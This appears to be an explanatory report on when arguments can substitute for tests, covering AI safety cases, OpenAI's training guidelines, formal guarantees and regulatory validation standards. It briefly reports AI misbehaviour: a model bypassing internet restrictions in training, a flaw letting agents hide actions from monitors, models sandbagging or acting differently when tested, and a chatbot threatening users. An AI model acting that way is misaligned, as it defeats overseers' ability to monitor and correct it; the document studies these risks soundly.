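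In the template's example of an easy attack, a "technical non-expert" looks for flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. The fear is that the model would let this person work as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The third step assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for AI models as for people, but models often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. A developer could check this assumption by also testing some difficult tasks.

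The proxy tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. To set a limit, the developer needs to know how well people of different skill do on the same puzzles. Suppose apprentices solve 40 out of 100 and non-experts solve 5. The developer could set the limit at 25 to leave a margin below the apprentices' score, and a model that solves 12 would pass.

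The margin has to allow for later improvements. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a buffer for a year of expected progress in prompts and in the software around the model, and for some further training. The model in the example stays below the limit if a year's progress doubles its score from 12 to 24. But a score of 12 out of 100 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%, and doubling that gives 40%, the same as an apprentice. The forecast that progress will only double the score is also theoretical evidence.

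The eighth step can fail if the testers don't try hard enough or if the model deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues assume that it can't fail in any other important way, and say they have no evidence for this. They also assume that they have considered everything that matters in choosing the puzzles. They think that knowing whether an analysis is complete may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

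The developer also states what would reopen the case, such as a new kind of attack or a tool that raises the model's score beyond the buffer. These conditions are useful only if the developer can still act on them. Nobody can take back an open-weight model, so Goemans and colleagues say that a case for releasing one may need more foresight about how people could misuse it.

### How much confidence the steps allow

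The template treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could give each claim a probability. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the seven steps after the first, and the steps were independent, the chance that all seven hold would be about 70%.

A very low risk is hard to establish when a step in the argument might fail, even though a failed step need not lead to disaster. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. If the argument has a 30% chance of failing somewhere, the developer must show that the chance of such an event would still be less than about one in three million per year if it did fail. The inability argument cannot support that figure, because it no longer applies if the model has the ability.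 Goemans and colleagues chose a verbal standard instead, because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than anyone could achieve.

The template is now mostly obsolete for the most capable models. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software, so Anthropic could not have argued that the model lacked this ability. Developers of such models need another argument: control (safeguards would prevent the harm), trustworthiness (the model would not cause the harm even if it could) or deference (a trustworthy AI adviser judges the system safe).

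### From proposals to practice

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both referred to safety cases in their frameworks by the end of 2024. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes one developer's pledge to provide an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on the risks of new models. These contain much of the evidence that a safety case would need, but Feakins and colleagues note that they usually leave the argument about risk implicit.

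OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models bypassed internet restrictions during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.) Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

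The guidelines cover training the model, containing it and monitoring its actions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls them a good list of aspirations but does not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries that listing risks one by one protects only against the risks on the list.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models three days after publishing the guidelines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI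 said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this by late October. If a safety case relied on that monitoring, an outside reader would have had to rely on OpenAI's own statement that it had been repaired.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release to customers.

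OpenAI's leaders then proposed that every developer show it has adequate safeguards before a model crosses a capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because those values come from the company's internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

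### Proof relative to a model of the world

Most safety cases rely on a mixture of tests and judgement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee, at its strongest a mathematical proof. In this approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification for every input, or with a stated probability, provided that the world behaves as the model predicts.

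If an AI system controlled the pumps in a city's water supply, the world model would consist of equations for flow and pressure, and the specification would be that no pipe exceeds its bursting pressure. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of sensor readings could make the system break this rule. The world model should cover every effect of the system that matters to the specification, but it need not describe the whole world. Where possible, it should err toward including too many outcomes, even some that could not happen. If its designers forget that a valve can stick, the proof does not cover that case.

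If *ε* is the chance of harm that the verifier has established within the world model, and *δ* is the chance that the world model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters, then

chance of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*

With *ε* at one in a billion and *δ* at 1%, the guarantee is only that the chance of harm is at most about 1%. A better proof would not improve this bound. Reducing *δ* requires comparing the world model with observations, so the guarantee still depends on empirical evidence.

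Engineers have plenty of such evidence for water pipes. For an AI model that answers biology questions, however, the world model would have to predict what millions of people might do with the answers, and nobody has a tested theory of that. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct" and suggests that guarantees could cover only some parts of a system. It also describes turning some of what an AI system has learned into ordinary code that people can verify, but this works only for skills that can be written down as a method, such as steering a rocket, and not for skills such as recognising a face.

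Supporters hope that AI systems can learn the world models themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which systems learned simplified models of their surroundings with a measurable error, and proposes that systems keep correcting these models. This gives some reason to trust a world model, but an error measured in familiar conditions may be much larger in new ones, where unexpected harm is most likely.

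*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews research on the world models that AI systems use to plan, and concludes that their safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone". Errors in what the system observes or remembers, for example, can also lead to unsafe decisions. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal proof will work for general-purpose AI, since engineers have long questioned how practical it is even for modest software. For now, formal proof looks more promising for small components with a precise job than for deciding whether to release a general-purpose model.

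### Can developers judge their own case?

A company that argues for the safety of its own product has a reason to stop looking for problems once the argument seems good enough. Feakins and colleagues report that one critic, Greenblatt, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call the worst outcome "paper safety", meaning a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to gather evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair defence of the method, but the company still has the same reason to stop looking for problems.

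OpenAI's September guidelines are meant to counter the incentive. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new finding might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. These checks are useful, but the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI.

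On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
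- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of detected attempts is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how such cuts weaken its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

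### Does the method fit AI?

An aircraft engineer can predict how a wing will behave under an untested load because a well-tested theory of materials links that load to measurements. No comparable theory links an AI model's training to its behaviour in a new situation. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no stable scientific consensus on advanced AI and that most standards for managing AI risks date from before general-purpose models. In its November account, OpenAI accepts that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment means that a model does what its developers intend.

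One reply is that a safety case would at least reveal this gap. If nobody can write a convincing case for a very capable model, that is a reason to wait. This reply is sound only if the company or a regulator is prepared to block the release on those grounds, even while competitors go ahead.

Unlike wings, AI models also face people who try to make them fail. If one request in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will seldom make it by accident, but attackers will search for it and tell one another when they succeed. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Engineers who calculate how often a component will fail do not usually have to allow for either problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that arguments about safety and arguments about security have historically belonged to separate fields, and that previous attempts to combine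 them met practical difficulties. Developers can hire people to attack the model, but the evidence this produces is limited by those people's skill.

Feakins and colleagues, who are specialists in safety assurance, also think that AI researchers have borrowed the method badly. Some of their complaints are about form. The template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, gives evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument for why that evidence is enough. The main complaint from Feakins and colleagues is that AI safety cases have mostly concerned the moment of release, when the developer argues that it has looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Aircraft makers ensure safety through engineering decisions made throughout the design, rather than relying only on test planes not having crashed. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this criticism, because they apply while the company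 is still training the model.

Supporters of safety cases for AI argue by analogy, pointing to the method's long use in nuclear power and aviation. But if AI developers leave out what made the method useful there, that record gives little reason to trust it in AI. The record is also weaker than it looks, because there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents even in those industries.

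Even so, a safety case can show critics which assumptions to question. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below the company's Critical level for hacking. A safety case for that judgement would include the assumption that, because the model failed against two web browsers, it would also fail against well-defended systems in general. A critic could then ask why OpenAI chose browsers and whether Sol would do better against something else. OpenAI could also use the written assumption to decide what to test next, though writing it down would not make it more likely to be true.

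## When should reasoning be enough?

A developer's safety case, a regulator's calculation or a forecast of how a gene will spread can contain a mistake that nobody notices, even when every assumption is written down. Anyone who accepts an argument in place of a test also accepts some chance that the argument is wrong, and that chance may be the larger danger when the stated risk is very small.

### Allowing for a mistake

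Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The full risk is

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound) × (chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed) × (chance that it is flawed)

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but by at most one in a billion.

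The 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess with some support. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for serious errors that other scientists notice, so the real rate of flaws is probably higher. More people review a regulator's file than review most papers, but the company that supplied the file wants a particular answer.

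Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. The EPA's advisers probably made a calculation mistake when they printed a resistance frequency of 0.05, since their own figures used 0.005. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their model, so they expected at most 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using an incomplete theory, and better arithmetic would not have corrected his estimate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth.

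A worst-case calculation gives little protection against the second and third kinds of mistake, because assuming the most dangerous value for every known input doesn't account for inputs that nobody included.

Physicists faced this problem before they opened a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. One fear was that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of it. An influential paper put the risk below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people can only look for such evidence on a planet that has survived. The corrected estimate put the risk below one in a trillion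 per year, so the conclusion held despite the flaw.

Some experts claim more certainty than any argument can justify. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about such risks, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could be that confident that a long argument contains no dangerous mistake.

### The tomato calculation again

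Calgene estimated that bacteria would take up the tomato's resistance gene at a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ a day. Suppose, for illustration, that its argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that would raise the rate to 10⁻⁹, the rate at which bacteria become resistant by mutation. The expected rate is then

(3 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁹ × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻¹²

This rate of gene transfer is over 300 times Calgene's figure, but still only a thousandth of the mutation rate. A transfer would harm a patient only if the gene also reached a dangerous bacterium and made it resistant to a drug that the patient needed.

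The answer depends heavily on how bad the flaw could be. If it raised the rate to 10⁻⁶ instead, the expected rate would equal the mutation rate. Calgene's account of digestion and DNA uptake cannot rule that out, because in this scenario that account is wrong. But the background argument still holds, because even at 10⁻⁶ a heavy tomato eater would gain about 40 million resistant gut bacteria a day, or 0.1% of the 40 billion that person might already carry.

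Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of second argument, provided it doesn't depend on the first. They praise a safety analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which Mangano co-wrote, for using three arguments. The first was that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If that theory was wrong, a second argument, about their electric charge, would apply. If both failed, the long lives of certain dense stars would show that the black holes grew too slowly to matter. The FDA's salmon assessment had no independent backup argument.

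Ord and colleagues admit that the formula is hard to apply because the risk if the argument is flawed is usually unknown. An assessor can still use the formula to see which number is missing, and a file without evidence on that number has not established that the risk is very low.

### What regulators ask of a model

Some regulators already have rules for accepting a model in place of a test. For example, an engineer may use a computer simulation to predict whether a metal implant will crack inside a patient. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on guidance the agency had issued two months earlier, explains how to judge whether such a simulation is good enough.

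The company first states a precise question, such as whether the implant resists cracking under the heaviest expected load, rather than a broad one, such as whether the device is safe. It then describes what the model will contribute and what other evidence will bear on the same question. From this it rates model influence, which is how much the decision relies on the model, and decision consequence, which is how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. Together these determine the model risk, and the higher the risk, the more rigorously the company should validate the model.

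Validation here means comparing the model's output with observations that nobody used to build it. If the company validates the simulation by bending real implants, it might test one implant when the model risk is low and a statistically meaningful number when it is high. The FDA recommends that companies show it the plan before they do this work, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. Standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, similarly sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. The guidance doesn't specify how much validation is enough for a particular device, so companies and officials settle that case by case.

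The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) applies the same logic to medicines, advising companies to rate a model's influence as high if the model is the only support for a decision. By 2017, almost all applications for new drugs contained some modelling, according to the FDA's *Promoting Innovation in Medical Product Assessment*.

Regulators of chemicals often have to judge a substance that nobody has tested on animals. They can use a model that predicts toxicity from chemical structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) asks for five pieces of information about such a model:

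- exactly what effect it predicts
- an unambiguous method of calculation
- the kinds of chemical for which it is reliable
- measures of how well it fits known data and predicts new data
- an explanation of the mechanism, if possible

Even a model that meets all five can give a bad answer about a particular chemical. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), assessors should therefore also check, for each prediction, whether the user entered the right data, whether the model covers that kind of chemical, and whether the prediction is reliable and good enough for the decision. *Determination of “Fitness for Purpose” of Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* argues that assessors apply the OECD's original principles in the same way whatever the purpose. The 2023 framework partly addresses this criticism by letting the purpose determine how much uncertainty is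 acceptable.

A similar check on coverage would have exposed the weakness in Calgene's use of a *Streptococcus* rate for other gut bacteria.

The OECD's "if possible" means that a predictive model can be acceptable even if nobody knows why it works, as long as it predicts well. A good record of forecasts could likewise partly make up for the lack of a theory of how AI models behave. But a record covers only the kinds of cases that produced it, and the most capable new AI model is always outside that range in at least one respect.

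### How much evidence should AI policy require?

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had also argued against the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements, including one from seventeen academics who wrote that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

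Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever gathering that evidence. Developers hold most of the information and need not share it, so a government that waits for evidence may wait a long time. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against them in court.

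They add that a clean record can be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring risk assessments or incident reports. They accept that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence and cost little. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 process measures they list, while the United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. California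 and New York have since passed disclosure laws of the kind Casper and colleagues wanted.

This is a persuasive case for disclosure, but the historical part of the argument is weaker. Casper and colleagues cite tobacco, acid rain and climate change, where industries demanded more evidence to delay action on dangers that proved real. These examples show that such demands can be dishonest, but not how often they are mistaken. With recombinant DNA, the disaster people feared from the laboratory strain did not happen. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen academics had industry connections that their article did not disclose. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make the conclusion false.

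The report that Newsom commissioned took a broader view of evidence than his veto might suggest. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count prediction, modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, as well as observed harms. They note that randomised trials can often be required in medicine because its science is mature, and that the science of AI is not. Like Casper and colleagues, they recommend policies that generate evidence. Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of the seventeen academics' article, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans imply. They still dispute how strong a forecast must be to justify a burdensome restriction.

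*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and urges governments to seriously consider requiring developers to get approval for their most advanced models. It cites an earlier paper on the idea, Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI*, and recommends taking preparatory steps first. The FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, so approval is workable for some AI products. However, those devices have stated medical uses, and the FDA's method of judging a model begins with a precise question. "Is this chatbot safe?" is too vague, as the same question would be about an implant. An approval agency would have to ask something narrower, such as whether the model, with its safeguards, would let a novice carry out a particular kind of attack.

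### Eight criteria

The formula, the regulators' standards and the cases suggest eight criteria for deciding whether an argument can stand in for a missing test. The combined list is new, and no regulator has adopted it. The table shows where each criterion comes from.

| Criterion | Mistake it guards against | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A validated mechanism | Trusting a theory that nobody has checked | FDA guidance on validation; optional for the OECD |
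| Inputs measured independently | Borrowing a number from the wrong species, or from someone who wants a certain answer | Extends OECD checks on data |
| A bounded consequence if the argument fails | Treating an unlikely disaster as no disaster | Ord and colleagues, and the salmon ruling |
| A record of past predictions | Trusting a model that fits only old data | OECD, and Ord and colleagues |
| Reversibility | Discovering harm that nobody can stop | New, from Bt corn and gene drives |
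| No feasible test skipped | Choosing inference because it is cheaper | New, from monarchs and the rootworm |
| Independent review | Overlooking an error in one's own work | Ord and colleagues, and the courts |
| Monitoring with a stated trigger | Seeing a problem and arguing about whether it counts | New, adapted from AI safety cases |

Ord and colleagues suggest a demanding form of independent review. One team tries to estimate the risk objectively, a second tries to show that the danger is real, and the two exchange criticism over several rounds. The National Research Council gives another reason to involve outsiders. Officials use risk analysis both to choose a policy and to persuade the public that the choice is legitimate. They can freely try different assumptions when they are only choosing, but when they also need to persuade, people who distrust them will suspect that each change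 favours one side.

The next table applies the criteria to six cases. The ratings are judgements based on what people knew when they first made each decision, except for the gene drive, a type that spreads from a few insects, which is rated on what is known now. The inability argument is the one OpenAI made for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open-weight model is gpt-oss.

| Criterion | Tomato gene | Bt refuges | AquAdvantage salmon | Gene drive | AI inability argument | Open-weight release |
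|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated mechanism | Yes | Yes | For containment | In cages only | No | No |
| Independent inputs | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Bounded consequence | Yes | Mostly | Not analysed | No | No | Partly |
| Past predictions | Few | Few | Few | None outdoors | Few | Few |
| Reversible | Partly | Partly | Until fish escape | No | Mostly | No |
| No feasible test skipped | One skipped | Some skipped | An analysis skipped | Tests under way | Few skipped | Few skipped |
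| Independent review | Yes | Yes | Partly | Starting | Partly | Partly |
| Monitoring with a trigger | No | Yes, but slow | Review of each new farm | Little use | Possible | Little use |

The criteria are not equally important, so adding up the good ratings would be a mistake. Two of them, bounded consequences and reversibility, determine how much harm an error can do, and therefore how well the argument must meet the other six.

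The tomato gene does poorly on several rows, but the decision was still sound because even a large error would have done little harm.

For Bt refuges, whether reasoning is enough depends on the pest. The EPA had good reason to approve Bt corn against the European corn borer based on a model, because a failure would deprive farmers of a useful toxin but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Approval against the rootworm was harder to defend, because researchers could have measured the toxin dose and the beetles' movements first.

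The salmon argument was strong enough for a few closed facilities but not for a growing industry.

The gene drive has the worst combination of ratings, since nobody can bound the consequence or reverse the release. Officials could monitor its spread but would have no good way to stop it. Better modelling alone should not be enough to justify release. A drive that spreads only above a certain frequency would strengthen the case more than another simulation of the original design, because it would improve the ratings for both consequence and reversibility.

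OpenAI's inability argument for Sol had no theory behind it, but a modest argument is acceptable when the company can still restrict the model and would notice misuse before serious damage occurred. Switching the model off the next day would do little against an attack that takes minutes.

### When nobody can take the model back

Once a model's weights are openly released, its developer can no longer switch it off, and licences do little to limit how people use it. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it. A user who trains a model further for a harmless purpose may also accidentally weaken its safeguards, and standard tests often fail to detect the change.

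The argument for an open-weight release therefore has to hold for much longer. Suppose that each year brings a 10% chance of a new tool or training method that would make a particular model dangerous. The chance of this happening within five years is then 41%. A company that runs the model on its own servers can reconsider every few months, but a company that has published the parameters cannot withdraw them.

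Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, with wider access only after credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks. They do not conclude that every model should stay closed, because researchers can study and adapt open models, and people in poorer countries benefit from free access. There is no common standard for deciding when to widen access, so one company may publish a model as capable as one that a competitor considers too dangerous to open, and the competitor's caution then achieves little.

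A developer could make the decision partly empirical by running a model on its own servers first and publishing the parameters later. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. A similar delay would give the developer time to see how people try to misuse the model. The developer would learn less about what people could do after removing the safeguards. The best available evidence on that is a deliberate attempt to build a dangerous version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

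OpenAI also argued that comparable open models already existed, much as the case for the tomato relied on existing resistance. OpenAI's argument is less secure because developers may have justified releasing those earlier models in the same way.

### Should a ban meet the same standard?

International trade law puts the burden of proof on the country that wants a restriction. The National Research Council gives the example of Australia, which tried to keep out frozen Canadian salmon for fear of fish disease. The World Trade Organization made Australia accept the fish or pay a steep fine, because Australia had not produced a sufficiently quantitative risk assessment. The council's committee nevertheless thought the risk of disease was serious. Accepting only quantitative evidence can therefore block a reasonable precaution.

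An argument for restriction can also be weaker than an argument for release and still be enough. To support release, an assessor may need to show that the chance of disaster is below one in a billion, and even a small chance that the argument is wrong can be far larger than that. Suppose a critic puts the chance of disaster at 1%. If there is a 50% chance that the critic's argument is worthless, and no risk in that case, the overall risk is still 0.5%, which is far above one in a billion.

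Taken alone, this reasoning would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that it doesn't arise for AI because people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. The estimates are indeed not tiny, but they are mostly expert judgements with no record of success. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that there are no past data to calibrate such estimates against.

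Ord and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. But no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the imagined dangers cancel out. A warning deserves weight when it comes with a mechanism that would make harm more likely if we act than if we don't. The case against mirror bacteria includes such a mechanism, and researchers can safely test parts of it.

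A restriction does not need a fully validated mechanism, but it should fully meet some of the other criteria. Officials should run any cheap and safe test that could show the restriction is unnecessary, let outsiders examine their reasons, and state what would make them lift it. When the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5, it neither published detailed reasons nor said what would end the suspension.

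How much evidence a restriction needs should also depend on how burdensome it is. A duty to report incidents creates some paperwork for a developer, so a plausible concern is enough to justify it. A short pause while testers finish their work needs a specific reason to worry, such as the one OpenAI had when early tests of Astra could not rule out a critical hacking ability. A permanent ban needs much more evidence, because people may go without the benefits for decades and never find out what they were. Its supporters should be able to show that the harm would be severe and irreversible, and that no milder restriction would prevent it.
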